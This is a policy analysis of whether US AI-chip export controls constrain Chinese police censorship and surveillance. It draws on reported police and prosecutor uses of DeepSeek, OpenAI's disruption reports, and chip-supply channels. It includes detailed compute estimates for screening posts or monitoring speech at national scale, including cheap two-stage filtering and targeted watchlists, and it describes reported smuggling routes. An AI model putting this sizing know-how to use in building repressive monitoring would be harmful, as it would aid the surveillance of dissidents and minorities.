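DeepSeek and most other commercial Chinese models handle the minority languages Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean poorly, according to ASPI, because a few million speakers are too small a market to justify the expense. The state is instead funding a national laboratory, set up in 2023 at Minzu University in Beijing, that develops models in all four languages. The laboratory's stated goal is to build a platform for "public-opinion prevention and control" that monitors posts and gives early warning of trouble.

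Progress in minority languages looks slow. *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026) was written four months after a law took effect that requires the deletion and reporting of content harmful to "ethnic unity". It reports that the models it tested would still write hate speech in Kazakh and Mongolian on request. This is indirect evidence about censorship, because writing hate speech is a different task from detecting it, but a model whose restrictions fail in Kazakh probably judges Kazakh posts badly too. Lopez and Ottinger conclude that AI policing under the law is weaker than most people assume, and that the state's work on language data hasn't reached the commercial models.

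The main shortage for minority-language models seems to be text, which no export rule covers. There are few clues about hardware, but in September 2025 China Mobile's Tibet branch sought a contractor to move a Tibetan language model onto servers with Ascend chips, designed by the Chinese company Huawei. The word "move" suggests that the model already ran on other hardware.

### Police, prisons and prosecutors

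DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published its R1 model in January 2025, and within weeks public bodies were announcing that they used it. In February, Hangzhou said it had added R1 to its "City Brain", which gathers data from across the city. The police of Weiyuan County in Gansu wrote that their DeepSeek platform could "analyse suspect trajectories and vehicle characteristics". In March, the prison administration of Fujian province described using DeepSeek to build a "knowledge graph" of prisoners from their communications, family background and risk reports.

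Prosecutors in Shanghai added DeepSeek to a case-handling system the same month. A prosecutor who disagrees with the system's recommendation to prosecute has to explain why and fill in an approval form.

ASPI warns that agencies and vendors both have a motive to exaggerate in these announcements, and it did not check their claims in detail. A county police bureau that says it has "integrated" DeepSeek may have a tool that reads intercepted messages, or just a chatbot that drafts reports.

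It is also hard to tell the hardware from the model's name. The full R1 has 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek also trained Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers and published six of these smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, under the R1 name. The smallest runs on a laptop, while the full model needs a server with several high-end chips. ASPI names no chip in its account of the police and prison cases.

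Police-linked researchers have also published tools. *How Chinese police infiltrated and monitored the dark web* (Zhang, 2026) describes a group that collected material from the Chinese-language dark web, which people reach through anonymising software, and built AI tools to classify what was sensitive or illegal. Much of that material concerns ordinary crime, but the same software could sort political writing if someone changed the categories.

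Some suppliers in this market have been on the Entity List for years. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) names two of them as partners of GoLaxy, a Chinese monitoring company. One is a subsidiary of iFlytek, which began in voice recognition. iFlytek was listed in October 2019, and five years later, according to ASPI, 89 judicial bodies, including 28 courts, were using its language model. The listing may have delayed or weakened the model, but it did not prevent courts from using it.

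### Accounts that OpenAI closed

OpenAI has published several accounts of users in China who asked its models for help with surveillance tools. Only *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) identifies the model inside a tool. It describes a group that used OpenAI's models to debug code and write sales pitches for software that searched X, Telegram, Reddit and other platforms for discussion of Chinese politics, especially calls to attend human-rights protests. The pitches claimed that the results went to Chinese embassies and intelligence agents. The model that appeared most often in the code was llama3.1:8b, an eight-billion-parameter model from the American company Meta, run through Ollama, a free program for using models on one's own computer. Ollama's standard version of the model is about five gigabytes, small enough to fit on an ordinary gaming graphics card. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone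 had used the tool.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a user who wanted promotional material for a social-media "probe" that could scan six platforms for ethnic, religious and political content. Another user, probably connected to a government body, wanted help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The system would compare transport bookings with police records to warn of travel by people on a watchlist. Although the proposal calls it a model, an ordinary database could do this.

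The most informative case, from early 2026, appears in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish reports on "cyber special operations" against dissidents. According to the reports, 300 people in one province worked on the operations. They used AI to translate and to monitor and profile targets, and had experimented with DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8, which finds objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm that they had tried these models, but it matched other details, including a rare hashtag, to real posts, so the user was probably not making everything up. Such requests have continued. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026), published in June, describes accounts that probably originated in China and wanted help designing systems to monitor social media.

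These cases are a skewed sample, because OpenAI sees only the people who use ChatGPT and competes with the makers of the other models. Still, in the two cases where models are named, the operators asked ChatGPT to help with code and paperwork, while the monitoring relied on models that anyone can download.

### Why a published model separates training from use

Developers of open-weight models have already paid for the training. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens. The eight-billion version needs two operations per parameter to read each token, and training triples that, as it does for face models:

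15 trillion × 16 billion × 3 ≈ 7 × 10²³ operations

Adapting the finished model to censorship takes far less computation than training it. If the 133,000 items in the leaked dataset average 1,000 tokens each, one pass through them takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the computation used in the original training. A single T4 running at a fifth of its peak speed would need six days, and the job fits in its memory if only a small share of the parameters is adjusted.

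Export controls can't remove a model that is already on a police server, and they slow a police supplier only if it needs something better than the published models. DeepSeek trained the model behind R1 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. If tighter controls delay the next Chinese models, police may get a better model later than they otherwise would, but they can still use the ones published before then.

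Running the model is different, because whoever uses it has to supply the chips every day.

### Screening 250 million posts a day

The number of chips a job needs depends on how much text there is and how large the model is:

chips = tokens per day × 2 × parameters ÷ (86,400 × operations per second on each chip)

Nvidia's published peak speeds for 16-bit numbers are 65 trillion operations a second for the T4 and about 990 trillion for the H200. The estimates assume a fifth of peak speed, as with face recognition.

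At 200 tokens each, 250 million posts come to 50 billion tokens. The eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 needs 8 × 10²⁰ operations to process them, which would occupy about 710 T4s or 47 H200s. Posting peaks in the evening, so a platform that wanted to delete posts within seconds might need twice as many chips.

At two or three thousand dollars each, 710 T4s would cost about $2 million. If human reviewers took ten seconds per post, a platform would need about 87,000 of them on shift every day, which would cost more than $50 million a month at the wages ASPI found. The platform could pay a smuggler several times the normal price for chips and still spend far less than it would on reviewers.

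Both volume and model size change the number of chips in direct proportion:

| Model | Parameters used per token (billions) | 250 million posts: T4s | 250 million posts: H200s | Everyone's speech: T4s | Everyone's speech: H200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, smallest | 0.5 | 45 | 3 | 6,200 | 410 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 710 | 47 | 100,000 | 6,500 |
| DeepSeek-R1, full | 37 of 671 | does not fit | 220 | does not fit | 30,000 |
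| Qwen2.5, largest | 72 | does not fit | 420 | does not fit | 59,000 |

The full DeepSeek-R1 uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it needs less computation than its size suggests, but the chips still have to hold all the parameters in memory.

The H200 figures are probably too high. Nvidia reported in 2024 that eight H200s generated up to 31,000 tokens a second with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, nearly three times the rate assumed here. Software for an old card like the T4 is unlikely to do as well, so one H200 may replace more than the 15 T4s the ratings imply.

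### Reading half an hour of everyone's speech

Half an hour of ordinary Chinese conversation is about 7,000 characters, or roughly 5,000 tokens with time and speaker labels. At half an hour per person, 1.4 billion people would produce 7 trillion tokens a day, 140 times the volume of the posts.

The eight-billion-parameter model would need about 100,000 T4s or 6,500 H200s. At this scale the T4 is no longer a sensible substitute, because a buyer would have trouble finding 100,000 of such an old card, and even more trouble housing and connecting them. The largest Qwen2.5 model would need about 59,000 H200s, roughly half the number of controlled chips that Bloomberg counted in companies' plans for Xinjiang and Qinghai.

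Monitoring speech also requires transcribing it. By a rough count, the largest version of Whisper, OpenAI's open-weight transcription model, needs about twice as many operations to transcribe half an hour of speech as the eight-billion-parameter model needs to process the transcript. Smaller transcription models need far fewer operations but make more mistakes.

With this much text, running a model soon takes more computation than training it. The eight-billion-parameter model would use more operations in one week of reading than Meta needed to train it. Police who use open weights don't have to train a model, but this saves them little computation if they want to read everything. A state that also wanted software agents to follow up on what the model found would need even more.

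The volume is large but feasible to process. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, said its models were processing more than 16 trillion tokens a day in May 2025, over twice as many as this job requires. Collecting the speech may be harder. Phone companies can record calls, but most people spend less than half an hour a day on the phone, and nobody has microphones in every home.

### Memory, price and competing demand

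The chip controls are most likely to have an effect when a model is too large for one cheap card. If each parameter takes half a byte, a T4 can hold a model of about 25 billion parameters and still have memory left for computation. Larger models have to be split across several cards, which exchange results for every token, and the connections between T4s are slow. The full DeepSeek-R1 at one byte per parameter would fill 42 T4s or five H200s.

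Memory speed matters too, especially when the model generates text, because it produces one token at a time and the chip has to read every parameter from memory for each one. A T4 reads 320 gigabytes a second, so with a five-gigabyte model it can generate at most 64 tokens a second for one user. An H200 reads 4,800 gigabytes a second, which raises that limit to 960.

Operators process many documents at once so that each reading of the model's parameters from memory serves all of them. But the chip must also store intermediate results for each document. With the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, these take about two-thirds of a gigabyte for a 5,000-token transcript, so a T4 can process about 15 transcripts at a time and an H200 about 200.

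A model has to generate very little text to label a post "sensitive". Models like R1, which write out their reasoning before they answer, need much more computing power. If a model wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning about each 200-token post, it would have to process six times as many tokens. The full R1 would then need at least 1,300 H200s for 250 million posts, instead of 220.

The export rules were slow to reflect this, because TPP ignores memory speed. Nvidia's H20 has 15 per cent of the H200's TPP but 83 per cent of its memory speed, so it is much better at generating text than its TPP suggests. The licence requirement of April 2025 covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory or connection speed. That requirement probably limited the running of large language models in China more than the TPP thresholds had.

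China's central government could afford to screen posts and read everyone's speech with language models even if export controls doubled the price of chips. If an H200 costs $2.50 an hour to own and run, screening the posts with the eight-billion-parameter model would cost about $2,800 a day. Reading everyone's speech would cost about $140 million a year with the same model and about $1.3 billion with the largest Qwen2.5 model. China spends around $200 billion a year on public security. A city government could not afford the most expensive option at the doubled price.

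Competing demand for chips may limit surveillance more than their price does. H200s used to analyse phone calls can't also serve a chatbot or train a new model, and the Chinese government wants its AI companies to succeed. With fewer chips in the country, a programme that needs 59,000 H200s would leave significantly fewer for other uses. A shortage would affect routine censorship less, because a platform that neglects it risks being shut down, so its engineers would probably cut the computing for other products first.

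Some researchers want to use this scarcity to limit surveillance. The Vanderbilt Institute of National Security's *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (2026) recommends stricter export controls as a key step against predictive surveillance. It analyses leaked documents from Geedge Networks, which sells a commercial version of the Great Firewall, China's system for filtering internet traffic. According to OODA Loop's *China Explores AI To Predict Potential Dissenters, Leaked Documents Show*, Geedge is developing products that combine location data with other records to identify people who might pose a political risk. Combining these records takes little AI computing. Stricter controls would have more effect if Geedge's customers wanted a large model to read and judge each person's file.

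### How police can get by with less

Police rarely need to run the best model on every post, because they can filter the posts with a smaller one first. If the smallest Qwen2.5 model screened all 250 million posts and passed on the most suspicious five per cent, the first stage would need 45 T4s. The eight-billion-parameter model could read those posts on 36 more. Even if the second stage used the largest Qwen2.5, 21 H200s would be enough.

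Authorities can also monitor a chosen list of people. Reading transcripts of half an hour of speech a day from each of one million people would take about 70 T4s with the eight-billion-parameter model, or 42 H200s with the largest Qwen2.5 model. By C4ADS's count, Chinese universities and research institutes openly bought more than 42 restricted chips in half a year, so a determined ministry could probably do the same. Monitoring all 25 million residents of Xinjiang this way would take about 1,800 T4s or 1,050 H200s.

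If a state's aim is to frighten people, reading a random sample of their conversations is enough. Reading one in 50 would take about 2,000 T4s for the whole country, and people would not know which of their calls the state had read.

Each shortcut makes the surveillance less effective. Language models attracted censors because they can recognise irony and allusion, but a small model misses some of it, and the posts it misses never reach the better model. Lists leave out people the police don't yet suspect. The controls may therefore give some protection to ordinary people who criticise the government privately or indirectly, but they do very little for a known dissident, whose messages can be processed by a model running on a single gaming card.

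## Repression that would need frontier computing

Defenders of the chip controls can accept nearly everything above about cameras, databases and small language models, but argue that the systems to worry about don't exist yet. On this view, the argument's first premise, that repression depends on capabilities that need controlled chips, is mostly false today but will become true within a few years, when it will be too late to start restricting chips. Whether this reply holds depends on how much computing power each of the feared systems would need, and how fast that amount shrinks.

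### The case for acting before the systems exist

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, has made the case most fully, in two essays. The first, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, came out in January 2025, when many people took DeepSeek's cheap and capable R1 model as proof that the controls had failed. Amodei argued that building AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. American companies would have the chips. If Chinese companies had them too, China could put more of its talent and money into military uses and perhaps take the lead. If they didn't, only the United States and its allies would have such systems for a while, and they might turn that temporary lead into a lasting one by using AI to help design better AI.

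This argument holds even if some chips are smuggled. Amodei wrote that the controls were not meant to stop a few tens of thousands of chips from being smuggled, and that a billion dollars of trade is much easier to hide than a hundred billion.

The 2025 essay is mostly about power between states. It mentions the Chinese government's human rights violations, but a footnote gives the goal as preventing military dominance. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) makes repression central. He argues that autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, that people are sometimes unwilling to be as cruel as the orders require, and that AI would remove this limit. He describes armed drones that could follow every citizen, software that reads all electronic communication and lists those who disagree with the government (even if they never said so), and personal AI companions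 that shape their users' opinions over years. He concludes that the United States should sell China no chips, chip-making tools or data centres, because chips are the tightest bottleneck and China is several years behind in making the best ones in quantity. He expects the decisive AI systems to arrive within those years.

Former US officials have made similar arguments. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, did so in an op-ed with Amodei. David Feith, who worked on China and technology policy in both Trump administrations, told a Senate committee in June 2026 that AI offers governments "personalized state power". Feith's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) describes this as the ability to track, influence or coerce particular individuals using their voices, locations, purchases, medical records and friendships. He fears that Beijing will build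 such systems into its government and then export them. He argues that the controls help by denying China time and scale as well as tools.

Much of Feith's list is data fusion, which the police in Xinjiang were already doing on ordinary servers. Amodei's list is more clearly about the future. He has a commercial interest, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, but he writes that the controls are not a way to avoid competition.

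### Agents that follow every citizen

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using other software. The censorship models described earlier evaluate one post at a time. An agent could keep a file on one person for months, detect that she has stopped phoning her brother, look up his travel records and determine whether to alert an officer.

Work like that needs a strong model, because the evidence is indirect and a mistake early in the file affects everything after it. It also needs a lot of chips. If an agent built on the largest Qwen2.5 model processed 100,000 tokens a day about each person, 20 times as much as in the earlier estimate for everyone's speech, covering 1.4 billion people would take about 1.2 million H200s. Amodei has surveillance on that scale in mind, and a country that can't buy the chips can't carry it out.

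Covering one million people in the same way would take about 840 H200s. So the controls could do a lot to limit a system that follows *every* citizen, but little to protect the people the police already distrust.

Following people by drone mostly takes computer vision, which runs on small chips, and an enormous number of drones. A small drone flies for perhaps half an hour on a charge, so following one person through a 16-hour day would take about 32 flights. Drone production and battery life limit this long before computing power does, and police can already get most of the same information from people's phones. Coordinating millions of armed drones against a crowd would be harder, and might need a frontier model.

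### Persuasion fitted to each person

Amodei's evidence for persuasion comes from current products. He cites "AI psychosis", in which long conversations with a chatbot seem to feed a user's delusions, and "AI girlfriends". He expects much more powerful versions to be able to brainwash many people, perhaps most, but he doesn't estimate how capable the model would have to be. If ordinary chatbots already have some of this effect, a state may not need to train a frontier model to get more of it. But brainwashing on the scale he predicts might still require a much better model.

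The computing needed to run such a system is easier to judge. An hour of conversation is about 10,000 tokens, so talking with everyone in China for an hour a day would take about 14 trillion tokens a day, less than ByteDance alone was already processing in 2025.

A government that controls the makers of popular chatbots can tell them to change how their products talk about politics. This takes almost no extra computing, because people are already talking to the chatbots. Chip controls would limit this only by making Chinese chatbots worse or scarcer in general.

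### Rule with fewer collaborators

The claim about collaborators is the most important in Amodei's essay, because it describes something that today's cameras cannot provide, however many a state installs. The system in Xinjiang depended on hundreds of thousands of officials and police, any of whom could have warned a neighbour or leaked a file.

AI could replace the desk work first. Beraja and colleagues found that police forces that bought more AI later hired fewer people, and agents could take over the remaining reading, cross-checking and form-filling. Current models aren't quite good enough to do this without supervision. In November 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models, including two of the best from Anthropic and OpenAI, on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee (*Our latest work*). A police force may have lower standards, as the buyers of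 Uyghur-detection software did.

Replacing the officers who make arrests would take reliable robots or drones that can act against people who resist. No such system exists, and developing one seems to require frontier training. Building the machines would also take factories, which China has.

### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

If a system needs a million chips today, the controls may stop it today. They won't necessarily stop it in three years, because the hardware needed for any given level of performance keeps falling. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the standard account. In their model, performance *p* depends on the money invested *i* through two functions:

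p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h converts money into computing operations and improves as chips get cheaper. The other function, f_a, converts operations into performance and improves as researchers find better methods. As both improve, reaching a given performance costs less, so more people can afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. Big investors therefore stay ahead even as everyone else reaches the performance those investors used to have.

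Their example is ImageNet, a standard test in which a model sorts photographs into categories. Training a model to 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Over those four years, the computing available per dollar doubled about every two years, a factor of 4. Better methods halved the operations needed every nine months, a factor of about 40. Together, these gains would cut the cost to about $6, close to the actual figure.

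Separating the two matters for export controls because a government can withhold chips but not published methods. A country limited to 2017 chips would still have got the factor of 40 from those methods, which would have cut its cost to about $25 in 2021.

Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed to train a language model to a given capability also falls by a factor of about six each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of running a model that achieves a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten a year, partly because of better hardware.

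Amodei knows this, and guessed that the cost was falling by about a factor of four each year. He argues that when a given quality gets cheaper, companies spend the same money or more on a better model, so the country with more chips keeps its lead.

Having better AI than a rival matters more in competition between countries than in repression. An army needs AI that is better than its enemy's, but a censor only needs a model that catches the joke. Pilz and colleagues call the point where further improvement stops being useful a performance ceiling, and their examples include face recognition and a language model in a content filter. If tracking citizens has a ceiling too, an autocrat only needs to reach it, however far ahead the Americans are by then. People might keep raising that ceiling by using better tools to evade surveillance, but in China the state decides which tools are legal.

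### How long a lead lasts

Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. In spring 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind. That July, the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat leading American models in tests of web-interface coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In late November, however, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported a gap of up to nine months.

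A simple formula connects such a lag to a shortage of chips. If the computation needed for a fixed capability falls sixfold a year, a developer with *R* times fewer chips, but the same methods, needs this long to catch up with an older model:

months of lag = 12 × ln(R) ÷ ln(6)

Amodei guessed in January 2025 that DeepSeek had a third to a half as many chips as the big American companies. The formula then gives a lag of five to seven months, though he estimated the actual lag at seven to ten. A tenfold shortage would give a lag of 15 months, and even a fiftyfold shortage would give only 26. The formula does not account for copying from a competitor's outputs, which shortens the lag, or for capabilities that depend on running many experiments, for which the lag is longer.

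Police need a model they can run, and that may come soon after. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models running on one top gaming card matched the best models of six to 12 months earlier. The data include scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of very difficult science questions:

| Leading model | Score | Small model that caught up | Parameters (billions) | Score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 31 | Phi-3 Medium, April 2024 | 14 | 33 | 10 months |
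| o1-mini, September 2024 | 62 | EXAONE Deep, March 2025 | 7.8 | 62.6 | 6 months |
| o1, December 2024 | 75 | EXAONE 4.0, July 2025 | 32 | 74 | 7 months |

Epoch's reference card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, has a TPP of about 6,700 and is export-controlled, but the three small models don't need a card that powerful. At half a byte per parameter, the largest takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on an RTX 3090, which is below the control threshold. The other two fit on a T4.

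The real lag may be longer. Epoch warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for the benchmarks. Recent models are also much larger. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) forecasts that one RTX 5090 will match GLM-5.2, a large Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, in roughly 18 months, around the end of 2027. GLM-5.2 was about as good at short hacking tasks as American models from February 2026, which would make the total lag between the frontier and one card about 22 months.

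Suppose that in January 2027 an American company releases the first model that can work as a case officer without supervision. With the eight-month lag that CAISI estimates, a Chinese company would match it in September 2027. A police bureau could run an equivalent model on a single gaming card by January 2028 if Epoch's range still holds, or by November 2028 on Osman's slower path.

One card would run a few agents, so following everybody would still take many cards. If the number needed fell by Amodei's factor of four a year, the 1.2 million H200s would become about 18,000 after three years. His figure seems to include better hardware, which the controls withhold. Removing a doubling from hardware every two years leaves a factor of about 2.8 a year, which would bring the number to 52,000 after three years. DeepSeek alone reportedly had 50,000 chips of the H200's generation in January 2025.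 The controls could plausibly delay a system of this kind by several years, much longer than they delay the first copy of the model.

### Military, weapons and cyber harms

For several of the military uses that the 2022 rule names beside surveillance, the need for powerful chips is much plainer.

*U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick 2026) draws on a CSET study of thousands of Chinese military procurement documents. The army wants AI that combines feeds from many sensors, runs language models and advises commanders, partly to make up for an inexperienced officer corps. Bresnick argues that these tasks need advanced computing, and that the army benefits from both the chips it gets through distributors and models, such as DeepSeek's, that others trained on American hardware. He adds that several military uses of computer vision don't need advanced chips, so, as in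 police work, only some tasks depend on them. Speed matters more in war, though, because a commander may lose if a system answers a minute late, while the same delay in finding a banned post does police little harm.

Weapons simulation can use almost unlimited computing. A program that models a warhead or the air around a hypersonic missile divides space into small cells and calculates what happens in each one, moment by moment. Halving the width of the cells multiplies their number by eight and usually requires time steps half as long, so the work grows 16-fold. Engineers can nearly always make use of a finer grid. The first nuclear powers designed warheads with computers far weaker than a modern phone, but they could also test them, and China stopped testing in 1996.

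Cyberattack is the clearest case where a lead in *training* matters. Defenders repair the holes they know about, so an attacker with last year's model is searching software that better models have already checked. Pilz and colleagues describe this sort of contest, in which a slight lead brings most of the reward. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. A later measurement, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, put the gap at six to seven months in October 2026. Running the attacks takes little hardware. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as an American model released less than seven months earlier, at an estimated $46 per attempt.

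Hacking also has both military and repressive uses. Chinese police rarely need to break into domestic messaging services, because the owners already cooperate, but they do need to break into the phones of exiles and of people who use encrypted foreign apps. If the controls slow the development of China's best hacking models, those people get some protection.

### What a delay is worth

Supporters of the controls argue that even a short lead, of some months or two years, has value if somebody uses the time. Bresnick calls the controls "a delaying tactic that buys the Pentagon time", during which American forces should protect themselves against AI-assisted surveillance and test their own systems. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. Pilz and colleagues argue more generally that developers of the strongest models encounter dangerous capabilities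 first, and can warn governments and build defences before those capabilities spread.

Analysts dispute how long the delay lasts. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that Chinese engineers were learning to use chips more efficiently because they were scarce, so the controls might be speeding China up. Amodei disagreed. He wrote that the controls weren't the main cause of DeepSeek's innovations and that DeepSeek's costs were in line with the normal yearly fall. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) concluded that the controls had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models, though they may have made it harder to deploy them at scale. That would fit the estimates above, in which the controls delay a nationwide fleet of agents more than the model itself.

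The value of delay is harder to defend for repression than for war or hacking, because the victims can't use the time in the same way. A bank can patch its servers and an army can change its tactics, but a resident of Urumqi can't secure the phone network against state surveillance. Amodei concedes that even if rival powers balanced each other, each could still repress its own population, which would have no powerful AI to defend itself. The essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* finds Amodei's argument strange because he accepts that the Chinese people are the most likely victims, yet offers stronger American weapons as part of the answer.

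Other action would therefore be needed during the delay. Amodei suggests that democracies could use their intelligence services to weaken autocracies from within, or that a coalition with a commanding lead could contain them and limit their abuses. He also suggests that governments could establish a taboo against mass surveillance with powerful AI and treat the worst cases as crimes against humanity. All of these are possible, but none is quick. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than a decade to negotiate, and governments had been trying to outlaw those weapons long before that. An eight-month lead would cover very little of such a process. A lead that kept growing because AI was improving AI would give more time, but it would help people in China only if the leading countries used it on their behalf.

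More modest uses of the time look easier. Software companies could use the best models to fix the security flaws that police use to break into phones, and some people will leave the country before the system is ready. Even if nobody outside the country does anything, the system can't identify anyone during a year's delay.

Part of that benefit disappears if the state keeps its records. If everyone in China sent 50 messages a day, they would produce about six terabytes of text daily, and a year of it would fit on roughly 110 large disks. Police who get a capable agent in 2029 could use it to analyze what people wrote in 2026.

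## How police in restricted countries can still obtain computing power

Most of the surveillance jobs estimated so far take between a few dozen and a few thousand powerful chips, though an AI agent for every Chinese citizen would take more than a million. The argument's second premise (that the controls keep chips from the police) and its third (that nothing else serves as well) therefore depend on how many chips a job needs. Chinese buyers have obtained computing power from old stock, cards below the control threshold, licensed imports, Chinese-made chips, smugglers and data centres abroad. Several of these sources have each supplied enough for ordinary police work, even though Chinese AI companies remain short of chips.

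### Stock from before the rules

Export controls do nothing about chips already in the country. Chinese companies could buy A100s until October 2022, and the A800 and H800, which have slower chip-to-chip connections, until October 2023. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips. About 100,000 A800s were due that year and the rest of the order in 2024, though the October 2023 rule would have stopped much of the 2024 delivery.

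The A800 has the same rated total processing performance as the A100, so 100,000 of them match about 32,000 H200s by that measure. That is roughly five times the computing power needed to run an eight-billion-parameter model on half an hour of everyone's speech every day. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in November 2023 that the company had enough chips for at least a couple more generations of its language model.

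Old chips stay useful to the police for longer than to a company competing at the frontier, whose rivals keep buying faster ones. A card that could match faces from 38 cameras in 2022 can still do so in 2027, if it hasn't broken. The existing stock also includes far more than AI chips. The Associated Press investigation published by Fortune (2025) reported billions of dollars in American technology sales to Chinese police, government and surveillance companies over 25 years.

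### Cards that need no licence

Nvidia sells gaming cards in China that it designed to stay under the export limit. The RTX 4090D, released in December 2023, is a slightly slower RTX 4090 with a TPP of about 4,700, just below the 4,800 threshold for gaming products. Its 24 gigabytes of memory can hold an eight-billion-parameter language model at 16-bit precision. Based on the card's rated performance, about 160 of them could screen 250 million posts a day with such a model, a task that would take 710 T4s.

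The H20 was more useful for running large language models. Nvidia reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter to April 2025, when the licence requirement for the chip began. At about $12,000 each, that was some 380,000 chips, with a combined rating equal to about 57,000 H200s. Reading everyone's speech with the largest Qwen2.5 model would take about 59,000 H200s. One quarter of legal sales therefore provided nearly enough computing power for the most demanding text-monitoring job estimated earlier, though the chips went mainly to internet companies with other uses.

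In July 2025 the US government promised to license H20 sales, but very little trade followed. Nvidia reported about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025. Chinese regulators had questioned the company about possible tracking features and discouraged Chinese firms from buying the chip.

### Licensed H200s

The first H200s reached China more than seven months after the January 2026 licensing policy, partly because the Chinese government also has to approve each import. In August, Beijing allowed the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the US had licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but that most had to stay outside the mainland. Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* that Nvidia left China out of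 its data-centre forecast even as the first chips shipped.

Nvidia's licensed sales of H200-generation chips to China lasted about three months. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that they totalled $2.4 billion in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping the chips. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

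If each chip cost about $30,000, Nvidia sold about 80,000 chips, or fewer if the sales total includes other equipment. The number inside mainland China could be much smaller, depending on how Nvidia counts chips that a Chinese company keeps abroad.

ByteDance and Tencent are not police forces, but both censor their own platforms, and Tencent sells moderation software to other firms. The licence conditions do little to restrict this. According to the text in the Federal Register, an applicant must list the remote users who are in China or belong to Chinese companies. That condition, like the screening of remote users, only restricts whom Tencent may rent the chips to, so it doesn't apply when a company uses them to delete political posts from its own service.

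### Chinese-made chips

Huawei's Ascend 910C is the main Chinese alternative. It performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 12,500, or four-fifths of an H200's. It has about two-thirds of the H200's memory speed and uses more power for the same work.

Estimates of Huawei's output differ widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. The market-research firm IDC counted about 812,000 Huawei cards among the roughly four million shipped in China in 2025, and put the combined share of all Chinese makers at 41 per cent. IDC's count probably includes many smaller inference cards. According to CSIS, Huawei also had a stock of more than two million processor dies made by the Taiwanese company TSMC, which it had ordered through other firms. By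 August 2026, James was describing the Chinese market as "cornered" by domestic chips.

Chinese chips are weaker for training than these ratings suggest. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips, that the attempt failed, and that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training while using Ascends for inference. Police use AI almost entirely for inference, so Huawei's chips are a better substitute for Nvidia's in a police bureau than at DeepSeek.

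Reuters reported in November 2025 that the Chinese government had told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and had ordered some unfinished ones to remove foreign chips. If that order holds, new police data centres wouldn't buy H200s even if Washington lifted every restriction, so the US controls would have almost no present effect on them. The controls contributed to the order, however, by giving Beijing a strong reason to distrust American supply.

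The defenders' best reply is that American and allied controls on chip-making machines and on high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor, limit how many Ascend chips Huawei can make. These controls matter more to the third premise than the restriction on finished Nvidia chips, because they restrict Huawei's substitutes as well as Nvidia's chips. They are probably why Kessler's estimate of Ascend production was in the hundreds of thousands, while Nvidia sells millions of chips a year.

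### Smuggling

American prosecutors have described several smuggling routes. In November 2025 they charged four people in Florida with exporting 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand, using a company that posed as an estate agent. In December a Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty in a scheme that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. Workers had relabelled the chips with an invented brand name. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro over $2.5 billion of servers sold to a company in Southeast Asia. They alleged that at least $510 million of those servers went on to China within a few weeks in spring 2025.

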